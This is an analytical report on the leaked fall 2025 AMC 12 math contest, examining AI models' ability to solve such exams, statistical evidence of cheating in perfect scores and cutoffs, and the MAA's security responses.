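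The large improvement came in 2024 with reasoning models, which companies train to work through many steps before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, solved an average of 1.8 of the 15 problems on the 2024 AIME, while the new o1 averaged 11.1 on a single attempt. When OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, o1's average rose to 12.5.

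The public could not yet use that version. The early release, o1-preview, came out two months before the fall 2024 AMC and solved about 45% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, or nearly 7 out of 15. AMC questions are much easier than AIME questions, so o1-preview could probably have solved most of the AMC 12, though a seller who relied on it alone would have risked several wrong answers.

A company's results on an old exam can mislead, because the questions and answers may have been in the model's training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this problem in *MathArena* by testing models on new contests soon after the contests took place. They found that many models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 AIME than their results on the 2025 exam would predict, after allowing for differences in difficulty. This suggests that the models had seen the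 older questions.

The jump that OpenAI reported was real, however. GPT-4o and o1 were both released before the 2025 AIME, on which GPT-4o scored 11.7% and o1 scored 81.7%. Another model, o3-mini, came out a few days before the exam and scored 86.7%, about level with the 84.4% that Balunovic and colleagues give for the top 1% of human participants. So nine months before the fall 2025 AMC, anyone could use a model that was about as good at the AIME as its best contestants.

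Models had improved by that fall. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 95% on the same AIME, although it came out after the exam, so its training data could have included the questions. Balunovic and colleagues found that it solved every algebra problem but only 81% of the geometry problems across the AIME and three other short-answer contests. Models tended to solve geometry problems through laborious coordinate calculations and had trouble with those that required spatial intuition.

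None of these later evaluations used the AMC 12 itself, so its difficulty for a 2025 model has to be inferred from the AIME. That inference is fairly safe because AIME questions are harder and lack the AMC's five answer options, which often expose a wrong answer because it matches none of them. Diagrams are the main reason for caution. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, found that even newer models struggled more with visual problems than their scores on harder written contests would suggest.

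By spring 2026, leading AI models had little room left to improve on written problems with short answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 AIME. The testing company Vals AI stopped running the AIME on new models because the leading ones already had near-perfect scores.

Progress on written proofs was faster still. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) found that few models scored above 5% on the 2025 USAMO. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model available before the problems became public, scored about 25%. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that on the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.4 scored 95%. GPT-5.5, released the month after the contest, scored 98%. In 2025, a contestant who got problems out of the room would have needed a strong mathematician to write the proofs, but a year later a model could write most of them.

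### Could a model finish in 75 minutes?

Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) lists how long each model took to answer a question, how much text it produced and what its maker charged. The company ran each model eight times on the 60 questions of the 2024 and 2025 exams. The table scales Vals AI's averages up to 25 questions, asked one after another. It prices all the text as model output, for which companies charge more than for input, so the costs should be slightly too high.

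| Model | AIME accuracy | Time for 25 questions | Cost for 25 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 122 minutes | $2.56 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 91% | 44 minutes | $0.57 |
| Grok 4 Fast (reasoning) | 91% | 14 minutes | $0.11 |
| o4-mini | 84% | 23 minutes | $0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 98% | 44 minutes | $3.21 |

The first four models were available before the fall 2025 contest, and three of them would have finished with at least half an hour to spare. GPT-5 would have run out of time if it answered the questions one at a time. But a user could submit all 25 at once, and GPT-5 would then need about five minutes for a typical question and somewhat longer for the slowest. These times are for AIME questions, and the AMC 12 should take less time, so "instantly" exaggerates the speed by only minutes.

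The costs are also consistent with separate measurements by Balunovic and colleagues. They spent an average of $4.83 running GPT-5 through a contest of about 32 problems, equivalent to $3.72 for the 25 problems on an AMC 12. Even that is less than 2% of the lowest price Tatler found for a set of AMC solutions in November 2025. Someone who already subscribes to a chatbot might pay nothing extra.

Accuracy is a larger obstacle than speed or price, at least for a customer who wants a perfect score. If a model answers each of the 25 questions correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect score is p^25. That chance is 28% at 95% accuracy, 47% at 97%, and 78% at 99%.

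The AMC 12 should be at the upper end of that range or above it, because most of its questions are much easier than the AIME's. *Math competitions*, an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, rates problems from different contests on a common difficulty scale. Public models solved more than 95% of problems rated up to 5, while GPT-5 solved more than 67% of those rated 6 to 7. Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap to reliability, meaning that a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on another. Repeated attempts therefore help, as they did for o1, and so does a human check, which may be why sellers still paid former olympiad contestants. On the fall 2025 12A, a single mistake in the answer key would have kept a buyer off the Distinguished Honor Roll.

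### Would the cheating have happened without AI?

The 2023 leak is the best evidence that this cheating could have happened without AI. The 12A leaked eight months after OpenAI reported GPT-4's poor score on the AMC 12, yet people sold the problems, and full solutions were online on the day of the contest.

Strong students have always been able to supply the answers. Every year some entrants get all 25 questions right in 75 minutes, under supervision and without help. A seller who had the 12A on 4 November 2025 needed only one person of that ability to spend part of an afternoon solving it. Getting the paper was the hard part, and none of the methods sellers described for getting it required an AI model that could do mathematics.

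AI does make the rest of the business easier, first by reducing the need for a skilled accomplice. Few students reach the national olympiads, and a seller who didn't know one of them, or someone of similar ability, once had trouble producing a reliable answer key. Now a dishonest competition manager, or a student who has photographed the paper, can get a good set of answers without asking anyone. Buyers who can get just the problems can also use AI to solve them instead of relying on the seller's solutions.

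A scheme that involves fewer people is also less likely to be discovered. The 2023 leak became public because someone asked for help with the questions on a forum. The poster's motives are unknown, but a person who wanted those answers in 2025 could have asked a model in private. Although no reporter has shown that AI kept a particular leak hidden, the lower risk of discovery may matter more than the hour or two that a model saves.

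How much that speed helps depends on when the exam leaks. If it leaks a full day before the contest, as in November 2025, it makes little difference whether the answers take ten minutes or three hours. Speed matters far more if a student photographs the exam at a morning sitting and a friend starts soon after, or if managers receive the exam shortly before it begins. The MAA told Tatler that in 2026 it released the AIME to managers 30 minutes before the exam window opened. One person would struggle to solve 15 AIME problems in half an hour, but a model working on them all at once could do it. Releasing an exam later still reduces the number of people who can copy it in time, but it no longer does much to stop them from getting it solved before the start.

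Sellers can use a model to solve the problems for a few dollars of computing instead of paying a person. There is no sign that this lowered prices for buyers. Tatler reported prices in the hundreds of dollars both in 2023, before models could do the work, and in 2025. These figures are too rough to measure a trend, but they suggest that customers were paying mainly for early access. If so, cheaper solving would have raised sellers' profits or allowed more people to become sellers, without making the product cheap.

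### Was it "AI-enabled"?

"AI-enabled" is too strong for the fall 2025 AMC 12 if it means that the cheating depended on AI. People could steal and solve a contest paper without AI, and had done both two years earlier. "AI-assisted" is better supported, because sellers described solvers who used AI, and the models available that fall were good enough to be useful. But all of that evidence comes from one student newspaper's account of the sellers' messages, and nobody has estimated what share of the answer keys involved a model.

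Tatler dates the organised trade to 2024 and 2025, when reasoning models became widely available, so AI may well have helped new sellers enter the market. But an earlier leak had already shown thousands of students how easily the exam could get out, and sellers had found a convenient marketplace in Discord. Either could have increased the trade without any improvement in AI, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI was responsible.

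The jump in perfect scores, which Javeri's subheading connects with AI, does not help separate these explanations either, because a student who memorises a correct key gets 150 whether an olympiad medallist or a chatbot produced it.

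## What do the scores show about how many cheated and whom they displaced?

The MAA's scores are the only evidence that covers everyone who sat the contest, including people who never used Discord. They show that far more entrants than usual got a perfect 150 on the 12A in fall 2025, probably 200 to 270 more. Cheating with a leaked paper is the most likely explanation for many of those scores. But AMC 12 scores well below the top also rose, by more than the extra perfect scores can explain. The AIME cutoff rose by little more than half as much as Tatler reported.

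### How many perfect scores were there?

Published figures for the 12A differ. Tatler reports more than 250, citing data published by the MAA, and the Saratoga Falcon reports around 300. Tatler also quotes Javeri, who puts the number at "well over 300" based on MAA charts. The figures for a normal year differ too. Javeri gives fewer than 30 for 2022, Tatler says the number rarely exceeded 30 in earlier years and never passed 46, and the Falcon gives a usual figure of about 50.

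The differences are smaller than they look, because a total slightly above 300 would fit the first two figures and someone reading a bar off a chart could easily be off by a few dozen. The number may also have fallen as the MAA disqualified people, since Tatler published its lower figure some months after Javeri's article, but nobody has confirmed that. Subtracting the highest earlier count from the lowest 2025 figure leaves about 200 extra perfect scores (250 − 46), while subtracting 30 from 300 leaves 270. If Javeri's count is right, the excess is somewhat larger.

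The Distinguished Honor Roll cutoff of 150, a perfect score, provides a rough check on the three press figures for perfect scores. The MAA gives this award to "approximately" the top 1% of entrants, or about 204 of the 20,438. If it sets the cutoff at the highest score reached by at least 1% of entrants, there were at least 205 perfect scores, which is consistent with all three figures. Because the 1% is approximate, the number could be slightly smaller. The 30 to 50 perfect scores of a normal year would be about 0.2% of entrants, which is very hard to reconcile with a cutoff of 150.

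The cutoffs below come from Areteem, whose historical results begin in 2020. A dash means the press accounts give no count for that contest.

| AMC 12A | Perfect scores | Top 1% cutoff | Top 5% cutoff | AIME cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 123 | 100.5 | 87 |
| Spring 2021 | – | 133.5 | 114 | 93 |
| Fall 2021 | – | 130.5 | 111 | 91.5 |
| 2022 | under 30 | 126 | 106.5 | 85.5 |
| 2023 | – | 136.5 | 112.5 | 85.5 |
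| 2024 | – | 135 | 111 | 85.5 |
| 2025 | over 250 to well over 300 | 150 | 127.5 | 96 |

The gaps in the second column are hard to fill because the MAA's old statistics site is gone. It listed the number of perfect scorers each year and how many entrants got each question right. In *Did anyone archive the AMC statistics from the old MAA website*, an Art of Problem Solving forum thread started in April 2025, one user said the servers were down, so even an archived copy of the page could no longer retrieve the data.

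### Did only the very top scores move?

The Falcon argued that cheating was a more likely explanation for the spike in perfect scores than an easy paper, because the rest of the distribution stayed roughly the same. An easier paper should raise nearly everyone's score, while a stolen answer key helps only those who have it. This is a good test, but the AMC 12 scores don't clearly show the pattern expected from cheating.

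The next table compares 2024 with 2025. The averages come from Pengi AI's *2025 AMC 10 and AMC 12 Cutoff Scores and Qualification Thresholds* (2025), which republishes an article by the tutoring firm Think Academy. The cutoffs come from Areteem. Think Academy and Areteem agree on all the 2025 cutoffs and the 2024 AIME cutoffs, but differ by up to 4.5 points on some of the 2024 award cutoffs.

| Contest | Average | AIME cutoff | Top 5% cutoff | Top 1% cutoff |
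|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12A | 56.6 → 64.4 | 85.5 → 96 | 111 → 127.5 | 135 → 150 |
| 12B | 61.7 → 66.0 | 88.5 → 100.5 | 114 → 127.5 | 139.5 → 145.5 |
| 10A | 58.0 → 57.1 | 94.5 → 105 | 105 → 112.5 | 132 → 136.5 |
| 10B | 61.8 → 57.0 | 105 → 99 | 112.5 → 105 | 135 → 133.5 |

The average on the 12A rose by nearly 8 points, and the extra perfect scores can explain only a small part of that rise. If 270 people who would have scored the 2024 average of 56.6 got 150 instead, their extra 93.4 points each would add about 1.2 points to the average of all 20,438 entrants. If each of the other cheats gained 40 points, it would take nearly 3,400 of them, or one entrant in six, to account for the rest.

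The choice of baseline matters, however, because the 2024 average was low. Pengi AI gives an average of 62.5 for the 2023 12A. The 2025 average was only about 2 points higher than that, while the top-5% cutoff was 15 points higher than in 2023, which is much closer to the pattern the Falcon described. But the 2023 paper had also leaked, so it is a poor example of an honest year. Pengi AI's older figures may also be unreliable, since its averages and award cutoffs for both 2022 AMC 12 papers and the 2023 12B are identical to those it lists for the AMC 10.

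The anonymous student campaigner who spoke to El Estoque made a similar argument about the score distribution. The student said that the average, the median and the middle of the graph had changed little between 2018 and 2023, but that 2023 had very high and perfect scores "that weren't there" in 2018. The campaigner called this suspicious but not definitive. The comparison stops at 2023, so it is evidence about the earlier leak but not direct evidence about fall 2025.

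The spike at 150 in 2025 does seem to be real, and we can check it without the MAA's chart. About 1,022 people (5% of entrants) scored 127.5 or more on the 12A. If 250 to 300 of them scored a perfect 150, the other 720 to 770 were spread over the 12 possible scores from 127.5 to 145.5, an average of 60 to 64 people per score. The number at 150 would be four or five times that average.

Many students can get perfect scores without cheating, because a student who could have solved harder questions gets the same 150 as one who could barely solve them all. If an entrant has the same chance p of getting each question right, a perfect paper is more likely than exactly one miss only when p is above 25/26, or about 96%. Few people are that accurate on a normal AMC 12, where almost no one can solve the last questions. Many more could be if the last questions were unusually easy.

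### What else could have raised the scores?

Easier AMC 12 papers would explain the higher averages on both the 12A and the 12B, and would be consistent with the lower averages on the AMC 10. Tatler found sellers offering solutions to both contests, so if cheating had been the main cause of the rise, we would expect the AMC 10 averages to have risen somewhat too. But buyers may have been mostly older students with college applications due, and nobody has published a breakdown by age.

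Students' impressions of the difficulty don't help much. SHS Maroon's *Inside America's Most Prestigious Mathematics Competition* (2025), from another student newspaper, reported a general view that the fall papers were extremely difficult. Both students it quotes were ninth graders who had probably taken the AMC 10. Their view is consistent with the lower AMC 10 averages but isn't evidence about the AMC 12.

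The best comparison is between the 12A and the 12B. A score of 127.5 marked the top 5% on both, and the average was slightly higher on the 12B, so by those measures the two papers were about equally hard for the people who took them. Yet the top-1% cutoff was a perfect score on the 12A and 145.5 on the 12B. The gap is what one would expect if a leaked key had produced a cluster of perfect papers on the first date and had circulated less on the second. The authenticated file that Tatler obtained was the 12A.

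The two cutoffs are only one question apart, so the difference isn't proof. The share of perfect scores on the 12B could have been 0.9% or 0.2%, and either would give a cutoff of 145.5. One very hard problem on the 12B, or the lack of one on the 12A, could have caused the difference. Publishing either the number of perfect scores on the 12B or the success rates on the last few questions of each paper would do much to settle this.

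A change in who enters can also raise cutoffs. The MAA's *2005* statistics page lists 83,728 official entrants for that year's 12A, about four times as many as in 2025. If the students who stopped entering were mostly casual entrants, the remaining field is stronger, and each percentage cutoff falls on a higher score. But that decline happened over twenty years, and nothing suggests a sudden change between 2024 and 2025. A smaller field also can't explain an increase in the number of perfect scores from 40 to 250, only an increase in their percentage.

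If many of the strongest tenth-graders had chosen the AMC 12 over the AMC 10 in 2025, the AMC 12 average would have risen and the AMC 10 average would have fallen, as they did. But it would take an extraordinary group of tenth-graders to add 200 perfect scores in one year. The MAA must know how many entrants came from each grade, and it used to publish averages by grade.

Pengi AI, which sells practice, attributes the rising scores to better preparation. That may well explain part of the slower rise in the top-1% cutoff, from 123 in 2020 to 135 in 2024, although leaks could also have contributed. But preparation tends to improve gradually, so it is unlikely to explain why perfect scores rose more than fivefold in twelve months. It also would not favour the 12A over a 12B held eight days later.

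The rise probably had at least two causes. Easier papers or a stronger field most likely raised AMC 12 scores broadly, and cheating then added a cluster of perfect scores on the 12A. If an easier paper also helped more students than usual earn perfect scores honestly, cheating accounts for only part of the 200 to 270 extra perfect scores.

### Why the count does not identify the cheats

Even if cheating explains the whole excess, some perfect scorers were honest. They would be nearly one in five if 46 of 250 perfect papers were honest, and one in ten if 30 of 300 were. Disqualifying everyone who scored 150 would punish dozens of the country's best young mathematicians who earned their scores. A surge in perfect scores can still justify an investigation, as it did at Mexico's national university, UNAM. *A top Mexican university used AI to prevent exam cheating* (Torres, 2026) reports that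 UNAM annulled about 3,000 of 150,000 admissions tests after such a surge.

The count also misses cheaters who scored lower. A buyer who wants only an AIME invitation doesn't need a score of 150 and can get a few questions wrong on purpose to avoid suspicion. According to Tatler, one seller told customers that "as long as you cheat well, you won't get caught". Other cheaters may have received only some of the answers, misremembered some, or used a key with errors.

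The widely leaked 2023 12A shows that a large leak need not leave many perfect scores in the results, so counting them can reveal little about how many people cheated. Tatler reported at the time that scores were higher than in previous years, citing a live MAA statistics page that soon disappeared. But if 46 is the highest number of perfect scores before 2025, the leak caused no spike close to the one in 2025. The top-1% cutoff was also slightly lower on the leaked 12A (136.5) than on the better-protected 12B (139.5). The MAA may have removed many suspicious results before it set the cutoffs, or most people who saw the problems may not have memorised all the answers.

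The MAA could learn far more from each entrant's individual answers. A common method for detecting copying looks for pairs of students who share an improbable number of wrong answers. It works badly on perfect papers, because two honest students with 150 also agree on every question, but much better when a seller's answer key contains mistakes. If a key has three errors, and an honest student who misses a question is equally likely to choose any of the four wrong options, then an honest student who misses those three questions has a (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, chance of choosing the same wrong answers as the key. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so the MAA would have to use the actual percentage of students who chose each one, but a dozen high scorers with the same three unusual mistakes would be very hard to explain without cheating.

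Success rates on single questions could help to estimate the total number of cheats. Most entrants already get the easy questions right, so a leaked key has little effect on those rates. On a question that 5% of the field would normally solve, 250 people with the answer would raise the success rate by about 1.2 percentage points, or almost a quarter. This method would count cheats who missed other questions on purpose as well as those who scored 150. The MAA would need a good estimate of how hard the question was for honest students, perhaps from results at test sites it trusts. It once published tables of how entrants answered each question, broken down by location, which would have let outsiders attempt the same analysis.

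A student who solves the five hardest questions but misses several easy ones may have memorised part of the answer key. Some honest students also make careless mistakes, so an unusual pattern is a reason to check the student's other results and the test site, but not enough to disqualify the student.

An even simpler way to estimate cheating is to compare scores with those from a second, closely supervised exam. *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person* (Morales, 2026) describes a class in which only two students came within 10% of their midterm score on the in-person final. Many entrants take both the 12A and the 12B, and high scorers go on to the AIME, so the MAA already has the data for comparisons of this kind. The share of perfect 12A scorers who then did poorly on the AIME would be especially useful. Some would be honest students who found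 the AIME too hard, but the MAA could allow for them by checking how perfect scorers did in earlier years. The estimate would still be too low if the people who cheated on the 12A also cheated on the AIME.

### Whose places did they take?

A simple calculation suggests that cheats took a large part of the AIME places. The MAA invites at least the top 5% of AMC 12 scorers, and 5% of 20,438 is about 1,022. If 200 to 270 perfect scores were illegitimate, they took about 20% to 26% of those places. This result depends on several assumptions:

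- The MAA offered exactly 1,022 places through the 12A and would not have added more.
- Every extra perfect score came from cheating.
- None of the cheats would have qualified honestly, on this paper or on another.
- The MAA had not already disqualified them when it set the cutoff.

The first assumption is wrong. The top-5% cutoff on the 12A was 127.5, but the AIME cutoff was 96, so the MAA invited many more than 1,022 people. Areteem's *2020 AIME Cutoffs Released* (2020) explains that the two cutoffs were often the same until 2020. They have been far apart on the AMC 12 ever since. The 20% to 26% figure therefore describes Distinction, the award for the top 5%, not AIME invitations.

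It is unclear how many people qualified through the 12A. Novo Ambiente's *The Aime Cutoff 2023 Scores Vary*, a low-quality web page that seems to copy its figures from the AoPS Wiki, puts the 2023 cutoff at about the top 16% of entrants. The same share in 2025 would be about 3,270 people. That may be too many, because only about 5,500 people from all four papers took the AIME in 2026, so the table also includes 10%. Its last column shows how far the cutoff would fall if the MAA removed the 200 to 270 scores and gave their places to the next-highest scorers.

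| Share of 12A entrants invited | Places | Share of places taken by 200–270 cheats | Fall in AIME cutoff without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,022 | 20–26% | – |
| 10% | 2,044 | 10–13% | 6–8 points |
| 16% | 3,270 | 6–8% | 3–4 points |

The 16% case shows how the last column is calculated. Of the 3,270 people invited, 1,022 scored at least 127.5, which leaves about 2,250 between 96 and 127.5, or 71 per point. Filling 200 to 270 empty places at that rate would lower the cutoff by 3 to 4 points. This assumes that scores just below 96 were as common as those just above. They were probably somewhat more common, in which case the cutoff would fall less.

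The number of honest students displaced may also be lower than the number of cheats. A student who bought the answers and scored 150, but could have scored 110 unaided, would have qualified for the AIME anyway and so displaced nobody. If half the buyers were that strong, only 100 to 135 honest students lost an invitation because of the extra perfect scores. But cheats who scored between 96 and 145.5 and would not have qualified unaided each displaced someone too, and the count omits the students they displaced.

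If only 50 of the perfect scores were genuine, about 150 of the roughly 204 top-1% awards should have gone to students who missed one or two questions. With about 60 people at each score, the cutoff would have been around 141. A student who scored 145.5 on the 12A did not get the award, though that score would have earned it in every other year since 2020.

### Did cheating raise the AIME cutoff by 20 points?

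Tatler reported that the AMC 12 cutoff for the AIME had jumped by nearly 20 points, the largest one-year increase in the contest's history, and blamed cheating for rising cutoffs. Areteem's figures show a rise of 10.5 points on the 12A and 12 points on the 12B. Each is the largest one-year increase for that paper since 2020, so the rise may be a record, but Areteem's data do not go back far enough to confirm it.

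The larger number, "nearly 20", may come from a different comparison. The AIME cutoff for the 12B rose by 19.5 points over three years, from 81 in 2022 to 100.5 in 2025. On Pengi AI's figures, the top-5% cutoff for the 12A, which is separate from the AIME cutoff, rose by the same amount between 2024 and 2025.

The extra perfect scores could not explain all of the real increase either. Removing them would lower the 12A cutoff by 3 or 4 points if the MAA invited 16% of entrants, and by 6 to 8 if it invited 10%. For cheating to account for all 10.5 points in the 16% case, about 750 of the entrants above the cutoff, nearly a quarter of everyone invited, would have to have cheated. About 500 of them would have scored less than 150. It is possible that this many lower-scoring entrants cheated, but nobody has found direct evidence of it, and the higher averages on both papers suggest a simpler reason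 for much of the rise.

The AIME cutoff rose more for the 12B than for the 12A, even though the 12B's top-1% cutoff rose less and no one has authenticated an early copy of the 12B. If people with stolen answers had been the main reason the cutoffs rose, the AIME cutoff should have risen more for the 12A, which had the surge in perfect scores.

Changes in the AIME cutoff do not directly measure cheating, because the cutoff also depends on the MAA's judgement. Between 2023 and 2024, the average score on the 12A fell by about 6 points, but the AIME cutoff stayed at 85.5. The MAA must have invited a smaller share of entrants in 2024, unless strong students' scores held up while everyone else's fell. That is partly what happened, since the top-5% cutoff dropped by only 1.5 points.

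Tatler also wrote that students with scores in the 100s "were cut" and that such scores would have guaranteed an honour in any earlier year. This is wrong for the AIME, since anyone who scored 100.5 or more on either AMC 12 paper qualified, but partly true of the top-5% award. On the 12A, a score of 115 would have earned that award every year from 2020 to 2024 but fell well short in 2025. A score of 105 would have earned it only in 2020.

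### The students who just missed

Dean Ballard, the Lakeside coach, told Tatler that without the more than 250 perfect scorers, "those who didn't quite achieve the cutoff this year likely would have." He is probably right about students within 3 points of the 12A cutoff, if most of the perfect scores were dishonest and the MAA would have sent the same number of invitations. For students a full question short, it depends on how many people the MAA invited and how many others cheated.

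The two Lakeside students whose near misses Tatler describes took the AMC 10, so the perfect scores on the 12A did not affect them. One scored 99 on the 10A, one question short of the 105 cutoff. The student believed that a cheater had taken a "rightful spot" in the AIME and that 99 would normally have been enough. A 99 would have qualified on three of the six previous 10A papers (fall 2021, 2022 and 2024) and missed by 4.5 points on the other three. It would also have qualified on the 10B eight days later, where the cutoff was 99.

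The other student had entered these contests since fifth grade, had prepared for three to four hours a week before the AMC 10, and missed qualifying by 4.5 points. Friends and classmates had expected the score to qualify. The result made the student question the MAA's integrity.

Several hundred people would have had to cheat to keep either of them out. SHS Maroon reports that the MAA now invites about 7% of AMC 10 entrants, which would be about 2,200 of the 31,608 people who took the 10A. The top 5%, roughly 1,580 people, scored at least 112.5. That leaves about 630 people in the 7.5 points between the two cutoffs, or 84 per point. At that rate, about 500 people above the invitation cutoff would have to be removed to lower it by 6 points, and about 380 to lower it by 4.5. No one has reported a surge in perfect scores on the 10A, and its top-1% cutoff was the same as in 2023. Cheating may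 have kept these students out, but an unusually strong set of results could have done the same.

Others were angrier. On one petition after the results, a high-school student in Texas described talking to people who had studied for months and taken the contest honestly, and who were now crying. The student argued that a high cutoff does nothing to stop cheating and leaves honest entrants to compete against people with the answers. *Respectfully request MAA to review and consider adjusting AIME cutoff threshold*, a petition with 181 signatures, asked the MAA to compare the results with the previous year's and adjust the cutoff. It claimed "verifiable evidence" from various institutions that the scores were out of line with past results, but included none.

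The request made some sense even without that evidence. The MAA's percentages are minimums, so it could have invited everyone within a few points of the cutoff without first working out who had cheated. On the 16% estimate, lowering the 12A cutoff from 96 to 92 would have meant inviting roughly 300 more people to the AIME. They would have included most of the students displaced by the extra perfect scores, along with some who would not have qualified even if nobody had cheated.

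## What has the MAA done, and has it worked?

The MAA's measures have not stopped its contests from leaking. It tightened distribution after 2023, but the 12A still leaked a day early in November 2025. Three months later, a copy of the second AIME was online hours before the MAA says any competition manager had it. The MAA caught some cheaters and banned some of them for life. The most encouraging evidence comes from the 2026 olympiads, where the director of one closely guarded site knew of no cheating at that site.

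### What the MAA has told the public

Dean Ballard, the Lakeside coach, wrote to the MAA about the fall 2025 contest and received an answer on 23 December. According to Tatler, the MAA told him it had strengthened security "across exam development, administration, and review" for the 2025–26 cycle. It said it kept some efforts private because publicity "would compromise their effectiveness". It also mentioned "established and digital review processes" for suspicious cases, without describing them. Two Reddit users posted the same text, addressed to "Community Member", so this was a standard reply. A third, who had asked about the cutoffs, was only thanked for the feedback.

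Kristin Morris, speaking for the MAA, confirmed violations to Tatler and said the MAA had responded with disqualifications "and, in some cases, life bans". She withheld the number of cases, the names and the criteria for identifying a violation, citing competitors' privacy and the MAA's security practices.

Those reasons justify withholding names, since most entrants are minors, and withholding detection methods, since a cheat who knows what triggers a review can avoid it. But they are poor reasons to withhold a national count of disqualifications, which would identify nobody. Outsiders could compare that count with the 200 or more extra perfect scores on the 12A. Ten disqualifications would suggest that the MAA had missed nearly everyone, while several hundred would suggest that it was catching cheats in large numbers.

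The timing of disqualifications also matters. The MAA does not move a cutoff after announcing it, so a later disqualification does not help the honest student who scored just below. While students were waiting for their results, SHS Maroon reported that the MAA was delaying official scores to check suspicious ones. The MAA may therefore have removed some cheats before announcing the cutoffs. If so, the cutoff for the top award on the 12A was a perfect score even after those removals.

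The MAA has not said whether it identified any seller or contacted the police. It announced a source after the 2023 leak, but does not appear to have done so for the November 2025 copy.

### The penalties

The written penalties for cheating are lighter for the AMC than for the later contests. Under the MAA's policies, a student who cheats on the AMC 8, 10 or 12 "may" be disqualified from the rest of the cycle, which runs from the AMC to the selection tests for the IMO team. After a second offence, the MAA may permanently ban the student from its contests. A student who cheats on the AIME or an olympiad "will" be disqualified from the rest of the cycle and cannot compete in later ones. In both cases, the student forfeits the cycle's awards, including those from contests already finished, and the MAA may delete past scores from its records.

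Under the policies, life bans should apply to repeat offenders and to people who cheated on the AIME or an olympiad, so the bans suggest that the MAA caught some of these people. But in its fall 2025 manual, the MAA warns more loosely that disqualified students may lose "potentially, future cycles", which could cover a first offence on the AMC.

A ban is a weak deterrent for many buyers. A student in grade 12 has no future contests to be banned from, and a younger student who wanted one good score for a college application may not plan to enter again. Losing the score is worse for them, particularly if the MAA tells a college that a reported score does not match its records. The policies on cheating set no penalty for an adult who leaks a paper or a seller who has left school, though the MAA can stop a site from hosting the contest, as it did after 2023.

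### What each measure can stop

In mid-2026 the MAA's contest page listed stricter vetting of new sites and managers, shorter release windows, digital protection against unauthorised access, and an email address for reporting threats to the exams.

Vetting can stop impostors, such as the sellers who registered as proctors, but not a real teacher who sells the exam paper. The MAA says these checks apply to new sites and managers and does not mention rechecking old ones, so an impostor it approved in 2023 might still have had access in 2025.

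Shorter release windows leave a thief less time to copy, solve and sell the paper. The MAA set the shortest window for the 2026 AIME, which managers were supposed to receive half an hour ahead, while AMC managers still had a day. Most schools don't have much to print, although printing is the obvious reason for the longer AMC window. The first AMC 12 of fall 2025 averaged 11 entrants per school and the AMC 10 on the same date averaged 16, so a school with average numbers in both needed fewer than 30 booklets. The MAA could shorten the AMC window too and make exceptions for large sites.

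The AMC's 16-hour testing window is the harder problem. Even if the MAA released the paper at 7:30 a.m. Eastern, half an hour before the first sites could start, a manager planning an evening sitting would have it all day. Releasing the paper late would work much better if every site also had to start at about the same time.

The address for reports is most useful before a contest, when the MAA can still cut off a manager's access or replace the paper. Replacing the paper requires a spare, however, and in 2023 the MAA used the leaked 12A despite four days' warning. After the contest, a report can lead only to disqualifications. The MAA also asks for "facts or documentation", which someone who has only heard rumours about a private server cannot supply.

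According to El Estoque, the MAA said by email that it uses "human resources" and "artificial intelligence" to detect anomalies in individual scores. This could catch a buyer who left no evidence except an answer sheet. But if a screening tool wrongly flagged 1% of honest entrants, it would flag about 200 students on the 12A, roughly as many as the extra perfect scorers, so staff would have to examine every case before punishing anyone. The MAA has not disclosed what its system flags or how often it is wrong, and its policies on cheating describe no appeal.

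SHS Maroon also reported that Art of Problem Solving closed its forums on the day of the contest to prevent cheating. That would stop a public post of the problems there from reaching thousands of entrants, but it does not affect private Discord servers. It could also make a leak harder to notice, since honest students discovered the 2023 leak through a post on those forums.

### The second AIME was online before managers had it

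The 2026 AIME is the best test of late release. Morris said that managers got it only 30 minutes before the window opened, but Tatler said it had verified that someone posted the second AIME at 5:46 a.m. Pacific time on 11 February, the day it was held. The newspaper described this as nearly five hours before the window opened at 11 a.m., though the gap is more than five hours.

The MAA's timetable explains the discrepancy. Sites had to give the AIME between 1:30 and 5:30 p.m. Eastern, so the window opened at 10:30 a.m. Pacific. That was 4 hours and 44 minutes after the post, which fits "nearly five hours". Tatler's 11 a.m. may be an error, or the time one school started.

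| 11 February 2026 | Pacific time | Eastern time |
|---|---|---|
| Copy appears online, according to Tatler | 5:46 a.m. | 8:46 a.m. |
| Managers receive the exam, according to the MAA | 10:00 a.m. | 1:00 p.m. |
| Testing window opens | 10:30 a.m. | 1:30 p.m. |
| Testing window closes | 2:30 p.m. | 5:30 p.m. |

If both accounts are right, the copy was online more than four hours before the general release, so it did not come from a manager's ordinary download. Someone who handled the exam earlier, at the MAA or a contractor, could have leaked it. The MAA may also have released some copies early. For example, it mails Braille copies of the AMC to managers, and if it does the same for the AIME, it sends those copies out well before exam day.

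The copy could also have come from an overseas sitting, but the only one with a known time was too late. A Hong Kong school's page, *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, scheduled the contest for 1 to 4 p.m. on 12 February. The start was 9 p.m. on 11 February in US Pacific time, more than six hours after the American window had closed. A Hong Kong sitting on the afternoon of 11 February would have finished before the copy appeared, but nobody has reported one.

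One of the accounts could also be wrong. Morris may have been describing the usual release and not every copy, or Tatler may have misread a time zone. Tatler does not explain where the copy appeared, how it checked the time, or how it confirmed the problems were genuine.

The four-hour window probably stopped students from finishing the AIME and describing the problems to a friend who was about to start, which is still possible on the AMC. The AIME takes three hours, so a site that must finish by 5:30 p.m. Eastern has to start by 2:30, two hours before the earliest group finishes at 4:30.

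Early access to the AIME was also worth more in 2026, because the MAA had doubled the weight of AIME scores in the olympiad index. An entrant who could solve eight problems and copied the answers to another five would gain 100 index points from the copied answers, as much as from 16 or 17 right answers on the AMC. AIME answers are also easy to memorise or hide, because all 15 are whole numbers below 1,000, with at most 45 digits in total.

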